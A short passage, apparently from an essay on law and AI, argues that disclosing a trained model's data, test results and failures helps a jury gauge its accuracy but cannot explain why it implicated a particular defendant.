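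Disclosure alone would help less with a trained model. Its developers generally cannot say what rule produced an output, so they cannot take informed responsibility for it in Koskinen's sense. They could disclose the training data, the test results and every known failure, and an opposing expert could run the model on new cases. This would help a jury judge how often the model is right. But if a defendant asked why the model had implicated him in particular, even an engineer who hid nothing might be unable to answer.
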